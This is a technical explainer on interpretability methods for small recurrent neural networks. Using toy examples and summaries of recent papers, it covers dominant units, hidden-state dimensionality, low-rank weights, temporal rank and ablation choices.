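# Low-dimensional bottlenecks and dominant units in small recurrent neural networks

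## What would it mean for a few units to carry a recurrent network?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running record of what it has read. Engineers have used such networks for speech, handwriting and text, and neuroscientists train them on laboratory tasks as models of brain circuits. The record is a list of numbers called the hidden state, and each number is the activity of one unit, also called a neuron. The network can retain information from earlier in the sequence only through this list. In principle, all the units could matter about equally, or a handful could matter far more than the rest.

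### The recurrent update

At each time step a plain RNN computes its new hidden state from the old one and the current input:

h(t+1) = φ(W h(t) + U x(t))

Here h(t) is the hidden state and x(t) is the input. The matrix W holds the recurrent weights, and its entry in row i and column j sets how strongly unit j acts on unit i. The matrix U holds the input weights. The function φ acts on each unit separately. Common choices are tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, and ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. A readout, y(t) = V h(t), converts the hidden state into an output.

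The network uses the same three matrices at every time step, so one can "unroll" it into a stack of identical layers, one per step. *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Neyshabur, Wu and colleagues, 2016) treats an RNN as a feedforward network of this kind, whose layers share their weights. A path is then a route from one input, through one unit at each later step, to the output. Because the layers share weights, a long path may cross the same connection hundreds of times, which compounds the effect of its weight.

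A plain unit overwrites its activity at every step, so it holds a value only if the recurrent weights happen to reproduce it. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units (GRUs) add gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. In *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) give the update for an LSTM unit's memory cell c as c_new = f·c_old + i·c̃, where c̃ is the new candidate content, f the forget gate and i the input gate. The cell keeps its value as long as f is 1 and i is 0. An output gate sets how much of the cell the rest of the network receives. A GRU uses a single update gate z to blend its old activity with new candidate content, h_new = (1 − z)·h_old + z·h̃. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares this gate to a valve that mixes hot and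 cold water.

### Four different claims

Someone who suspects that "a few things carry this network" might mean any of the following.

- A few units dominate. Removing one of them, by fixing its activity at zero or at its average (an ablation), damages performance far more than removing most others.
- The hidden state stays in a few dimensions. The state of a 100-unit network is a point in a 100-dimensional space, but in use those points may all lie close to a line or a plane.
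- The recurrent weights have low rank. Units then influence one another only through a few weighted sums of their activities.
- Influence runs along a few paths, out of the very many that the unrolled network contains.

A recurrent network can have a one-dimensional state without a dominant unit. For example, three ReLU units can add up a stream of positive numbers if every input weight is 1, all nine recurrent weights are 1/3, and the readout averages the three units. Starting from zero, the inputs 2, 1 and 4 produce the states (2, 2, 2), (3, 3, 3) and (7, 7, 7), and the output is 7. The three activities are always equal, so a single number describes the state. But no unit dominates, because holding any one of them at zero throughout reduces the output from 7 to about 3.7.

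If each unit instead connects only to itself, with strength 1, every hidden state stays the same, but the rank of W rises from one to three. In the original network, the first input reached the final output by 27 paths, each carrying 1/27 of it. In the new one, it takes three paths, each carrying a third. If the readout then uses only unit 1, the states are still the same and the output is still 7, but all of it now comes through unit 1. Finally, if each unit receives its own independent input stream, the output is the total of the first stream. Activity then spreads over three dimensions, but the output still depends only on unit 1.

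| Three-unit network | Units that matter to the output | Dimensions of activity | Rank of W | Working paths from first input to third output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recurrent weights 1/3, averaging readout | all three, equally | 1 | 1 | 27 |
| Self-connections only, averaging readout | all three, equally | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Self-connections only, readout from unit 1 | unit 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| As above, with separate inputs | unit 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

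The first three networks have identical activity. A complete recording of their hidden states could not tell an observer which one was running.

Trained networks can also combine low-dimensional activity with full-rank weights and a small set of unusually influential units. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained RNN-based agents to move along a virtual track and stop at a reward zone. On some trials no cue marked the zone, so the agents had to track their location by adding up speed. The first two principal components of the hidden state (the two perpendicular directions along which it varied most) were enough to decode the agent's location, but the recurrent weights had full rank. Most components drew on many neurons, and most neurons contributed to several components. A neuron's share in the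 leading components did not by itself show how influential it was. Manipulating fewer than 2% of the neurons shifted the agent's stopping point when the experimenters chose them by their effect on behaviour, but it took larger groups when they chose by component.

Low-rank recurrent weights do not guarantee low-dimensional activity. If the recurrent weights W are all zero, three independent inputs still drive three units in three dimensions. Wan and Rosenbaum (2025) give a less trivial example in *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*. They simulated a linear network whose recurrent weights were one strong rank-one term plus weak random connections, and drove each unit with its own fluctuating input. Activity was about as high-dimensional as the input. Its variance along the direction of the strong term was over 132 times smaller than along a random direction, because recurrent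 feedback cancelled the input there. They then made the strong term's sending and receiving directions perpendicular, without changing the distribution of singular values (the strengths of the matrix's separate terms). After this change, a single component accounted for more than 40% of the variance, and no other direction reached 2%. Their analysis covers networks near a stable resting point, so the results may not extend to every low-rank network.

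### Information that is present and information that is used

In the toy network that reads out unit 1 alone, units 2 and 3 also hold the exact running total. An observer could recover the total from unit 3 alone, but changing unit 3 does not affect the output.

Researchers usually test whether a network's activity contains some quantity by training a probe, a small classifier or regression, to predict the quantity from that activity. But a probe can succeed by picking up something merely correlated with the quantity, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, or by finding information that later stages of the network never use. Researchers test for use with an intervention, in which they change the activity and see whether the output changes.

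The two tests can disagree in both directions. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer that counts objects in images. In its final layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the image patches containing objects, yet replacing the activity of those patches with activity from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse on the same patches, but the replacement flipped the answer. These results cover only one architecture and one artificial task. In their work on "amnesic probing", Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed a property from a language model's representations and measured the damage. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that probe performance did not correlate with a property's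 importance to the task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that ablating the features that a probe and the model both relied on flipped the model's output substantially more often than ablating features only the probe relied on. Probes do find some of the features a model uses, but their weights don't show which ones.

### Local and distributed codes

The number of units that hold a piece of information doesn't determine whether the network uses it. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, distinguish local, sparse and distributed codes by the fraction of active units that carry the information. The extreme local case is the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a neuron that stands for one specific thing. A distributed code holds the information in a pattern over many units. One network can use both a local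 and a distributed code for the same information. In the 1,300-unit language model that Lakretz and colleagues examined, two units largely keep track of whether a distant subject is singular or plural, while a more distributed pattern also holds that information over short distances.

Distributed codes tend to have mixed selectivity, meaning that a single unit responds to a combination of variables. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* classified the units of an RNN trained to judge either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue. About 21.6% of the units responded to both the cue and the stimulus, and another 21.8% responded to both directions of motion.

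The way units mix variables affects the dimension of their joint activity. If two neurons respond to a set of stimuli in a linear mixture, their joint activity can lie on a line, as in an example in *Neural population coding*. Varied nonlinear mixtures spread the activity over more dimensions and make it easier for a linear readout to extract different variables. Computations that share neurons can still be separate. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, point out that the space could be rotated so that two independent computations each involve every neuron. Each computation would still have its own subspace (its own set of directions), and an experimenter could still disrupt one without affecting the other.

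### Why the choice of coordinates matters

In a network without φ, there would be no good reason to look at single units. One could apply any rotation matrix O to the hidden state, replace W with O W O⁻¹, adjust the input and readout weights to match, and get the same outputs from different units. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) makes this argument for a two-layer linear network, where an individual neuron could represent any feature.

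An elementwise nonlinearity removes this freedom. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but rotating (1, −1) counterclockwise by 45 degrees, applying ReLU and rotating back gives (1, −1), because the rotated vector has no negative entries. The axes along which φ acts are therefore special, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls them a privileged basis. Gates single out the same axes, since each gate multiplies its own unit. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with units but does not guarantee that they will.

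Researchers still disagree about how closely they line up in practice in language models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that a network's own neurons are its interpretable building blocks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neither work covers recurrent networks.

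Ranking the units of a ReLU network is complicated by the fact that units can be rescaled without changing the network's function. For any positive number α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), so multiplying everything coming into a unit by α can be offset by dividing everything going out by α. In an RNN, the unit's connection to itself is both incoming and outgoing, so the two factors cancel and its weight stays the same. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that every unit-by-unit rescaling that preserves a ReLU RNN's function has this form.

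In the toy network with self-connections and an averaging readout, rescaling unit 1 by 100 raises its input weight to 100, reduces its readout weight from 1/3 to 1/300, and changes the final state from (7, 7, 7) to (700, 7, 7). Unit 1 now has 10,000 times the variance of each of the other units, but the output is still 7, and holding unit 1 at zero still lowers it to about 4.7, the same as for either of the others. Variance is an even worse guide to a unit's effect on the output in the version with separate inputs, where the readout doesn't use unit 2. If unit 2 is rescaled there and the three streams vary by similar amounts, nearly all the variance in the network will lie along a unit that doesn't affect the output.

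Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, measured how rescaling affects a method that prunes a network by discarding its lowest-variance units. Across rescaled copies of the same feedforward network, the sets of units that the method kept overlapped by 0.35, compared with about a third for random choice. Multiplying each unit's variance by the squared size of its outgoing weights corrects the score in a feedforward network. It does so only partly in an RNN, because some outgoing weights lead to other hidden units, which have arbitrary scales of their own. Raw activity and raw weight size are therefore poor measures of importance in a ReLU network. Ablation avoids this problem whether it replaces a unit's activity with zero or with its average, because zero stays zero under rescaling and the average scales with the unit. Tanh units do not permit rescaling, except for a flip of sign.

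### Why small networks

Researchers can test every combination of units in a small enough network. *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of tiny trained models, includes RNNs that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. One of them has 16 hidden units and 432 weights. Ablating each unit on its own takes 16 experiments, ablating each pair takes another 120, and an ordinary computer can test all 65,536 subsets of units. The 1,300-unit language model has 844,350 pairs and far too many subsets to test them all.

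Being able to check everything in a network is still far from understanding it. The largest of its models that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and substantial effort on the 432-parameter network has not produced the same level of understanding. The number of paths becomes unmanageable first. With ten inputs and 16 units, the first input has 16¹⁰ possible routes to the output, or about 1.1 trillion, so even at this size one has to add paths up step by step instead of listing them.

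## How many dimensions does the hidden state use?

Researchers usually count the dimensions of a network's activity by applying principal component analysis (PCA) to a set of recorded states. The count depends on the network, but also on the inputs, the recording and the counting rule.

### From recorded states to a number

To apply PCA, an experimenter first runs the network on B sequences of T steps each and saves the hidden state at every step. This gives a table with T × B rows and one column per unit. The experimenter then subtracts each unit's average from its column. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) describes this procedure for recurrent networks with an added module modelled on the cerebellum.

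The next step is to compute the covariance matrix C, which describes how the units vary together. Its entry in row i and column j is the average product of the centred activities of units i and j, so its diagonal contains the variance of each unit. The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions v for which Cv = λv. Each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the activity along its eigenvector.

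The three-unit adding network passed through the states (2, 2, 2), (3, 3, 3) and (7, 7, 7). Each unit averages 4, so the centred activities are −2, −1 and 3, and every entry of C is (4 + 1 + 9)/3 = 14/3. Multiplying C by (1, 1, 1) gives 14 × (1, 1, 1). The first component is therefore the direction in which all three units rise together. It has a variance of 14, and the other two components have zero variance.

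In larger networks, components seldom have exactly zero variance, so one needs a rule for which components to count. A common rule takes the smallest number of components that together reach a fixed share of the total variance. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, one component covers 80%, two cover 90%, and a 95% threshold requires all three. The threshold differs across neuroscience studies, and 80% is a common choice (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021, *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*). *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) uses 95% for networks trained to sort users' requests by intent, and reports four dimensions for both a plain RNN and a GRU, and five for an LSTM. In *Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction coupling recurrent neural networks* (2026), two components hold about 88% of the variance of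 a 64-unit LSTM, so the network has at most two dimensions at an 80% threshold, but four at 95%.

The participation ratio avoids the threshold:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

For variances of 8, 1 and 1 this is 100/66, or about 1.5. If D variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly D, so it ranges from 1 to the number of units. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, call it a soft count. A tiny extra variance raises the rank of the covariance matrix by 1 but barely changes the participation ratio. Chun and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that a number of leading components equal to the ratio typically explains 70–80% of the variance. The participation ratio is therefore usually lower than a 95% count from the same data.

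Another soft count treats each component's share of the variance, p, as a probability and computes exp(−Σ p log p). *Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system* (2026) calls this the effective rank and reports it alongside the participation ratio. For variances of 8, 1 and 1, the effective rank is about 1.9. Different rules have now given counts of 1, 1.5, 1.9, 2 and 3 for the same variances, so a reported dimension is hard to interpret unless the rule is also stated.

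### What changes the count

The number of dimensions the hidden state uses depends partly on the inputs. In the three-unit network with separate input streams, activity filled three dimensions because the streams were independent. If all three streams carried the same numbers, the states would lie on a line, even with the same weights. Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2024) point out in *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* that brain activity recorded in the laboratory is often low-dimensional, but that this may be because the tasks are simple. Activity is typically higher-dimensional in complicated tasks or when the animal is left to itself. Input strength also matters. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) finds that the participation ratio of a randomly connected network varies non-monotonically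 with the strength of the external input.

The choice of time steps can matter just as much. In a chain of three units, each input enters unit 1, moves to unit 2 at the next step and then to unit 3. A single pulse of size a produces the states (a, 0, 0), (0, a, 0) and (0, 0, a). If a varies from trial to trial around zero, the states at any one step lie on a line, so their participation ratio is 1. Pooled over the three steps, the states have equal variance in three directions and a participation ratio of 3. Both values are correct, but the pooled one also reflects how the network moves its content between units.

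The participation ratio also depends on the scale of each unit, which is arbitrary in a ReLU network. Three independent units with variance 1 have a participation ratio of 3, but multiplying one unit's activity by 10 changes the variances to 100, 1 and 1, and the ratio falls to 1.04. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) notes that, in general, the participation ratio depends on the choice of variables. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation (z-scoring) brings the ratio back to 3, but it also gives a unit that hardly varies the same weight as one that varies a lot. The cerebellar study only centres its units, while the human-AI study standardises them. Clark and colleagues simulated networks of 5,000 units with unequal gains and found a lower dimension in the raw activity than in the normalised activity.

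Too few samples push the estimate down. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for P sampled stimuli and Q sampled neurons:

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true)

With a true value of 50, 100 stimuli and 100 neurons, the measured value is about 25. The rule assumes that all three quantities are large and that stimuli and neurons contribute evenly. The error comes from terms that multiply a sample by itself, so the corrected estimator averages only over products of different samples. Someone studying an artificial network can record every unit, so the 1/Q term drops out. The estimate would be about 33 with 100 states and close to 50 with 10,000. But successive hidden states in a sequence resemble each other, so 10,000 states from a few long sequences give less information than 10,000 independent samples.

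### Why low-rank weights confine activity

A limit on the dimension can also follow from the weights alone. The argument goes back to Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, and applies to networks that run in continuous time:

dx/dt = −x + W φ(x) + B u

Here x holds the total input to each unit, φ(x) is the units' output, u is the external input and B holds the input weights. Suppose that W has rank r, so that it is a sum of r outer products:

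W = m₁n₁ᵀ + … + m_r n_rᵀ

The first term, applied to φ(x), gives m₁ multiplied by the number n₁·φ(x). The other terms work the same way, so the recurrent input is always a weighted sum of the r vectors m₁ to m_r. The external input Bu is a weighted sum of the d columns of B, one for each input channel. Together, these vectors span at most r + d dimensions.

Now split x into a part inside this subspace and a remainder x⊥ perpendicular to it. Neither Wφ(x) nor Bu adds anything to the remainder, so only the leak term acts on it:

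dx⊥/dt = −x⊥, and therefore x⊥(t) = e^(−t) x⊥(0)

After five time constants, less than 1% of the remainder is left. The state can start anywhere, but it settles into the subspace.

Inside the subspace, one can replace the N units with a few coordinates. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, write x as a sum of the vectors m, with weights κ, and the input vectors, with weights v. Up to a scaling factor, the equations become:

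dκ_k/dt = −κ_k + n_k·φ(x), for k = 1 to r

dv_s/dt = −v_s + u_s, for s = 1 to d

A 100-unit network with rank 2 and one input channel thus reduces to three equations. The vectors n determine which patterns of activity drive the recurrent input, and the vectors m determine how that input is distributed across the units.

Activity may use fewer than r + d dimensions. In a rank-one network, if the units' output has no component along n, κ is zero and the response follows the input pattern, in one dimension instead of two. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic simulated 3,500 units with a rank-one term plus random weights, and applied a step input. The two leading principal components lay in the plane of m and the input pattern, as predicted. The random weights added activity in all the other directions, and this activity grew quickly with their strength, so the r + d limit holds strictly only when the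 weights are exactly low-rank.

A low-rank network can still have complex dynamics. Beiran and colleagues proved that a rank-r network can approximate any r-dimensional dynamical system over a bounded region if its units form enough populations, meaning groups whose weights follow different statistics. A network with a single population has at most two stable resting points, whatever its rank.

### When the nonlinearity comes last

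In the derivation, x is the input to the units before φ acts on it. The plain RNN's hidden state is instead the output of φ, φ(W h + U x). The sum W h + U x still lies in a subspace of at most r + d dimensions, but φ bends that subspace.

Suppose the input to three tanh units is always a multiple κ of (0.5, 1, 2), so it lies on a line. When κ is small, tanh hardly changes the input, and the activity points along (0.5, 1, 2). When κ is large, all three units saturate near 1, and the activity points along (1, 1, 1). κ still determines the whole state, but the states trace a curve, not a line. With more units and more varied weights and biases, the curve can span many more dimensions.

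Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues studied this effect in networks of the second kind in *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025). They trained low-rank networks to sort sequences of numbers and found that the linear dimension of the activity grew with the number of units but not with the rank of the weights. In a simpler test without dynamics, they passed points on a 10-dimensional sphere through random weights and a sine function. About half of the variance was in components that had little or no correlation with position on the sphere. They suggest that high-dimensional brain recordings could also come from a low-dimensional computation, though the simulations show only that this is possible.

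PCA on the hidden state of a plain RNN is therefore a poor test of whether its recurrent weights are low-rank. PCA on W h + U x is a better one. *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) used this test on networks trained to keep D running totals at once, and found that the inputs to the nonlinearity lay close to a D-dimensional subspace. Some discrete-time models avoid the problem by applying the nonlinearity before the recurrent weights. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fit such a model to neural recordings in *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics*. Its state is a linear function of a few latent variables and the inputs, plus noise. Gates in LSTMs and GRUs take the hidden state out of the low-dimensional subspace, as a final φ does, because each gate multiplies its own unit by a different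 number.

### Flat dimensions and curved ones

PCA gives the number of linear dimensions needed to contain the activity. Jazayeri and Ostojic call this the embedding dimension. They distinguish it from the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of continuous variables needed to locate a state on the curve or surface. A ring has an intrinsic dimension of one because a single angle locates any point on it. A flat circular ring has equal variance in two directions, so its participation ratio is 2, while a warped ring may need three or more dimensions. Jazayeri and Ostojic cite recordings of head-direction cells in mice. The joint activity of these cells forms a ring on which position follows the direction of the head, and the ring is so twisted that its embedding dimension is much larger than one.

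Estimating the intrinsic dimension requires other methods, such as the two-nearest-neighbour method, which uses the distances between each state and its two closest states. Chun and colleagues describe this method as insensitive to sample size but often very sensitive to noise.

The inputs limit the intrinsic dimension even when the weights have full rank. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (Pellegrino and Chadwick, 2025) proves that if m numbers are enough to specify any input sequence in a task, the states lie on a surface of at most m + 1 dimensions. This is because, in a network without noise that always starts from the same state, the current state depends only on the input sequence, which takes m numbers to specify, and the elapsed time, which takes one more.

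Here m is the number of values needed to specify the whole input sequence, not the number of input channels. A constant input that gives the sine and cosine of an angle uses two channels, but m is 1 because the angle determines both. Morse code uses one channel, but no fixed number of values can specify every message. Pellegrino and Chadwick put m at 1 for a standard timing task and 2 for standard decision and working-memory tasks. Their limit holds for any weights, trained or not, so finding that a network's states lie on a three-dimensional surface in such a decision task isn't evidence that training produced a compact solution.

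How the network stretches and shrinks that surface does depend on its weights. Pellegrino and Chadwick trained a network to report the sign of whichever of two noisy inputs a cue selected. For each cue, the states formed a three-dimensional surface, with one dimension for each input and one for time. They measured how far the state moved when each of the three changed slightly. Early in a trial, the network was about equally sensitive to all of them. By the time of the decision, its sensitivity to the irrelevant input and to time had fallen close to zero, leaving the surface nearly one-dimensional. In a second task, the network stored two angles and recalled them in order. During the delay, its states lay on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface with one dimension for each stored angle. At recall, the network compressed the dimension for the angle it did not yet need to report.

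Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for the curved surfaces that trajectories approach once fast transients have died away. For a 100-unit network on a similar cued decision task, with the inputs held fixed, they found a one-dimensional curve. A single equation for motion along it reproduced the network's behaviour with an error of about 3%. The curve has a stable point for each choice and an unstable point between them, and the relevant input shifts the unstable point so that most trajectories end at the correct choice. For a 100-unit network that produces sine waves, they needed a two-dimensional surface. In these cases the reduced model helps explain the computation in ways that the number of dimensions alone would not.

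### How many past inputs can still change the state?

A network can have high-dimensional activity without remembering much. Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, measure memory more directly. They take the hidden state at time t and ask how it would respond to a small change in each earlier input. The answers form a matrix of derivatives:

J = [∂h(t)/∂x(1), ∂h(t)/∂x(2), …, ∂h(t)/∂x(t)]

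The rank of J is the number of small changes to the input history that can have independent effects on the final state. It cannot exceed the number of units, because J has one row per unit. In the three-unit adding network, raising any input by 1 raises every unit by 1, so every column of J is (1, 1, 1) and the rank is 1. The final state retains the total of the inputs but not their separate values. In the three-unit chain, each unit holds a different one of the last three inputs, so the rank is 3.

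Because many directions may respond only weakly, Dobson and Ragni mostly report the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values of J divided by the largest square. If the squares are 8, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 1.25. This measure is closely related to PCA. In a linear network that starts from zero and receives independent inputs of equal variance, the squared singular values of J are proportional to the variances along the principal components of h(t). This proportionality no longer holds when inputs are correlated or units are nonlinear.

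Dobson and Ragni compared three networks with 200 units over 100 time steps. In an untrained plain RNN, the stable rank levelled off almost at once, far below 200, and only the last few inputs had much effect on the final state. A network with orthogonal recurrent weights, which preserve the length of the state, stayed sensitive to old inputs. Its stable rank levelled off later, but still well below 200, because the effects of different inputs came to point in similar directions. Dobson and Ragni conclude that keeping gradients from vanishing or exploding is not enough to keep past inputs distinct. Their third network is a longer version of the chain, with a block of units for every time step and fixed weights that move each block's content to the next block. Its stable rank grew steadily with time.

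They then trained all three types, with eight units per time step of the sequence. One task was to reproduce ten symbols after a wait of 100 or 250 steps, and another was to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 100 or 250 steps. Only the shift network solved both. The orthogonal network nearly solved the copying task at the shorter wait but then lost the ability, and the plain RNN diverged.

These results fit the idea that temporal rank limits memory, but rank is not the only difference between the shift network and the others. The shift network also has fixed recurrent weights and enough room to store the entire sequence. And the adding task needs very little memory at any moment, since a running sum of the marked numbers is enough. Dobson and Ragni argue that a low rank can still make such a task hard to learn, because it is hard during training to trace an error to the input that caused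 it. But their appendix shows that a higher rank doesn't always help. Among the nonlinear functions they tried in the untrained shift network, tanh gave the highest stable rank, yet the shift network with tanh failed to beat the baseline on the adding task.

Temporal rank also doesn't measure whether the network uses the inputs it retains. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (2025) uses a related measure for linear recurrences, the rank of the map from past inputs to future outputs. If the readout of the three-unit chain uses only unit 1, the output is always the latest input. The state still retains three inputs, but no past input affects any future output, so this second rank is zero.

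### Comparing the three ranks

The rank of the weights, the rank of the activity and the rank of the sensitivities can differ widely even among three-unit networks:

| Three-unit network | Rank of W | Rank of activity | Rank of sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds one input stream, all recurrent weights 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds one input stream, self-connections only | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chain, independent inputs | 2 | 3 | 3 |
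| Chain, one number repeated throughout each sequence, final states only | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| No recurrent weights, three separate streams | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The rank of W limits how many dimensions recurrent input can span, for every possible input, but the network may never use them all. The second row is an example, as are Hawes and Nolan's full-rank agents. The rank of the activity is the number of dimensions the state occupied under particular inputs, and in the fourth row it is low only because those inputs were repetitive. The rank of the sensitivities counts the directions in which inputs could have changed the state, including inputs that nobody presented. In a nonlinear network, this rank is valid only near the sequence at which it is computed. It also doesn't distinguish old inputs from recent ones, so the network in the last row has a rank of 3 but no memory, because all three directions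 come from the current input.

In some large networks, theory connects the weights to the dimension of the activity. Clark and colleagues define an effective rank for the weights by applying the participation ratio to the squared strengths of the weight matrix's rank-one terms instead of to variances. In their randomly generated networks, which are active without any input, the dimension of the activity rises with both this effective rank and the overall strength of the connections. The effective rank therefore can't be inferred from the activity's dimension without knowing the overall strength. Average single-unit statistics depend only on the overall strength, so recording units one at a time would miss the low-rank structure. Training and inputs may well change these relationships.

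None of these ranks can identify a dominant unit. For example, variances of 8, 1 and 1 along the principal axes give a participation ratio of about 1.5. They could come from three independent units, one of which varies far more than the others, or from three units with equal variances of 10/3 that mostly rise and fall together. More generally, rotating the coordinates can change which units carry the activity without changing the eigenvalues of C or the singular values of W and J.

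The weights of each unit in the leading components would distinguish these two cases, but they show only which units' activity varies. Dinc and colleagues took a rank-two network that stores two bits and added 100 units whose activity followed the stored bits but which had no structured influence on the original units. Even after they added random connections throughout the network, only disturbances to the original units could change the stored bits. PCA on the whole network would count the variance of both groups alike.

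## What does switching off a unit show?

An ablation tests whether a network depends on a unit. The experimenter has to choose what value replaces the unit's activity, at which time steps to replace it, how many units to ablate together and how to measure performance. Each choice can change which units look important.

### Choosing a replacement value

Setting a unit's activity to zero is a common way to switch it off, but this can change the output even when the unit carries no information about the input. Suppose a unit's activity is 5 for every input and the readout adds it to the output. Setting the unit to zero lowers every output by 5, while setting it to its average (mean ablation) changes nothing.

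Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the unit or larger component carried about the current input. Spoofing is the harm the replacement value causes by giving the rest of the network false information. The value may be one that normally occurs with a different input, or it may combine with the other units' activities in a way that never occurred during training. In the example above, all the damage from zeroing the unit is spoofing.

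Resample ablation replaces the unit's activity with its activity on another, randomly chosen input. The unit can take this value in normal operation, but the value often pushes the network toward the wrong answer. Counterfactual ablation uses the activity on a matched input, such as the same sentence with different names. The two inputs share most of their content, so the replacement is usually consistent with the other units' activities. But researchers have to construct matched inputs for every task, and the replacement may still contain useful information about the original input.

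Li and Janson propose using whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the intact network's output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component held at a, and the loss L measures how far apart the two outputs are. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average damage can't be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture. Any extra damage from setting the component to zero, its mean or a resampled value must therefore be spoofing.

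The best constant to replace a unit's activity with depends on the loss. Suppose a unit feeds directly into the output, and its activity is 0 on nine inputs out of ten and 10 on the tenth. Under squared error, the average damage is 10 from setting the unit to zero, 9 from setting it to its mean of 1, and 18 from resampling its activity, and the mean is the best constant. Under absolute error, the average damage is 1 from zero and 1.8 from the mean, and zero is the best constant.

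Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model without recurrence, which had to complete sentences with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. The ranking of components under zero had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking under counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.83 for the mean and 0.91 for the best constant. These components were attention heads and large blocks of neurons, so the figures may be quite different for single units in an RNN. But repeating the ablations with all three values takes little compute in a small network, and a unit that ranks high only under zero probably does so because of spoofing.

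### Damage that grows over time

In a recurrent network, the replacement value also affects later steps. In the three-unit adding network with recurrent weights of 1/3, holding unit 1 at zero throughout reduces the output from 7 to about 3.7. Setting it to zero only at the last step reduces the output to about 4.7, a loss of one third. The further drop to 3.7 occurs because the recurrent weights average the zero into the other units after every earlier step.

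The gap widens as the sequence gets longer. With unit 1 held at zero, an input loses a third of its remaining effect at each step, so in a sequence of ten inputs, less than 2% of the first one reaches the output. On long sequences, switching off any one of these three units would make it look indispensable, even though they are interchangeable.

An experimenter can limit this by ablating the unit at a single step or by cutting only some of its connections. To measure how much individual neurons influenced where their agents stopped, Hawes and Nolan set each neuron's recurrent outputs to zero but left its connections to the output layer intact. This isolates the neuron's influence through other neurons. Cutting only the connection to the readout isolates the neuron's direct effect. In the adding network, that effect is the loss of one third.

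LSTM units complicate the choice because each has a memory cell c as well as an output h = o·tanh(c), where o is the output gate. Zeroing h for one step hides c from the rest of the network but doesn't erase it, so c can still affect the output at the next step. A one-step ablation of h can therefore miss a unit that is storing information for later steps, unless the experimenter also zeroes c.

### Units that back each other up

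A single-unit sweep ablates every unit in turn and ranks the units by damage. It can overlook backups. If two units hold the same information and the readout can use either, removing one does no harm, so both look useless. A pair sweep also removes every pair of units and computes an interaction score:

I(a, b) = D(a, b) − [D(a) + D(b)]

The damage D is the intact network's accuracy minus the ablated network's. The table gives four examples, in percentage points, for a network that scores 100% when intact and would score 50% by guessing.

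| Relation between the units | Damage without a | Damage without b | Damage without both | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit can do the job | 0 | 0 | 50 | +50 |
| Each makes a separate contribution | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| The job needs both | 50 | 50 | 50 | −50 |
| b does harm that a prevents | 30 | 0 | 0 | −30 |

A positive score suggests that the units back each other up. A negative score is more ambiguous because it may only reflect the use of accuracy as the measure. Suppose a network is 100% accurate, and removing either of two independent units lowers its accuracy by 40 points. Removing both can't lower it by 80, because random guessing still gives 50%. The drop is then 50 points and the score is −30, even though the units don't interact. The log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one has no such floor.

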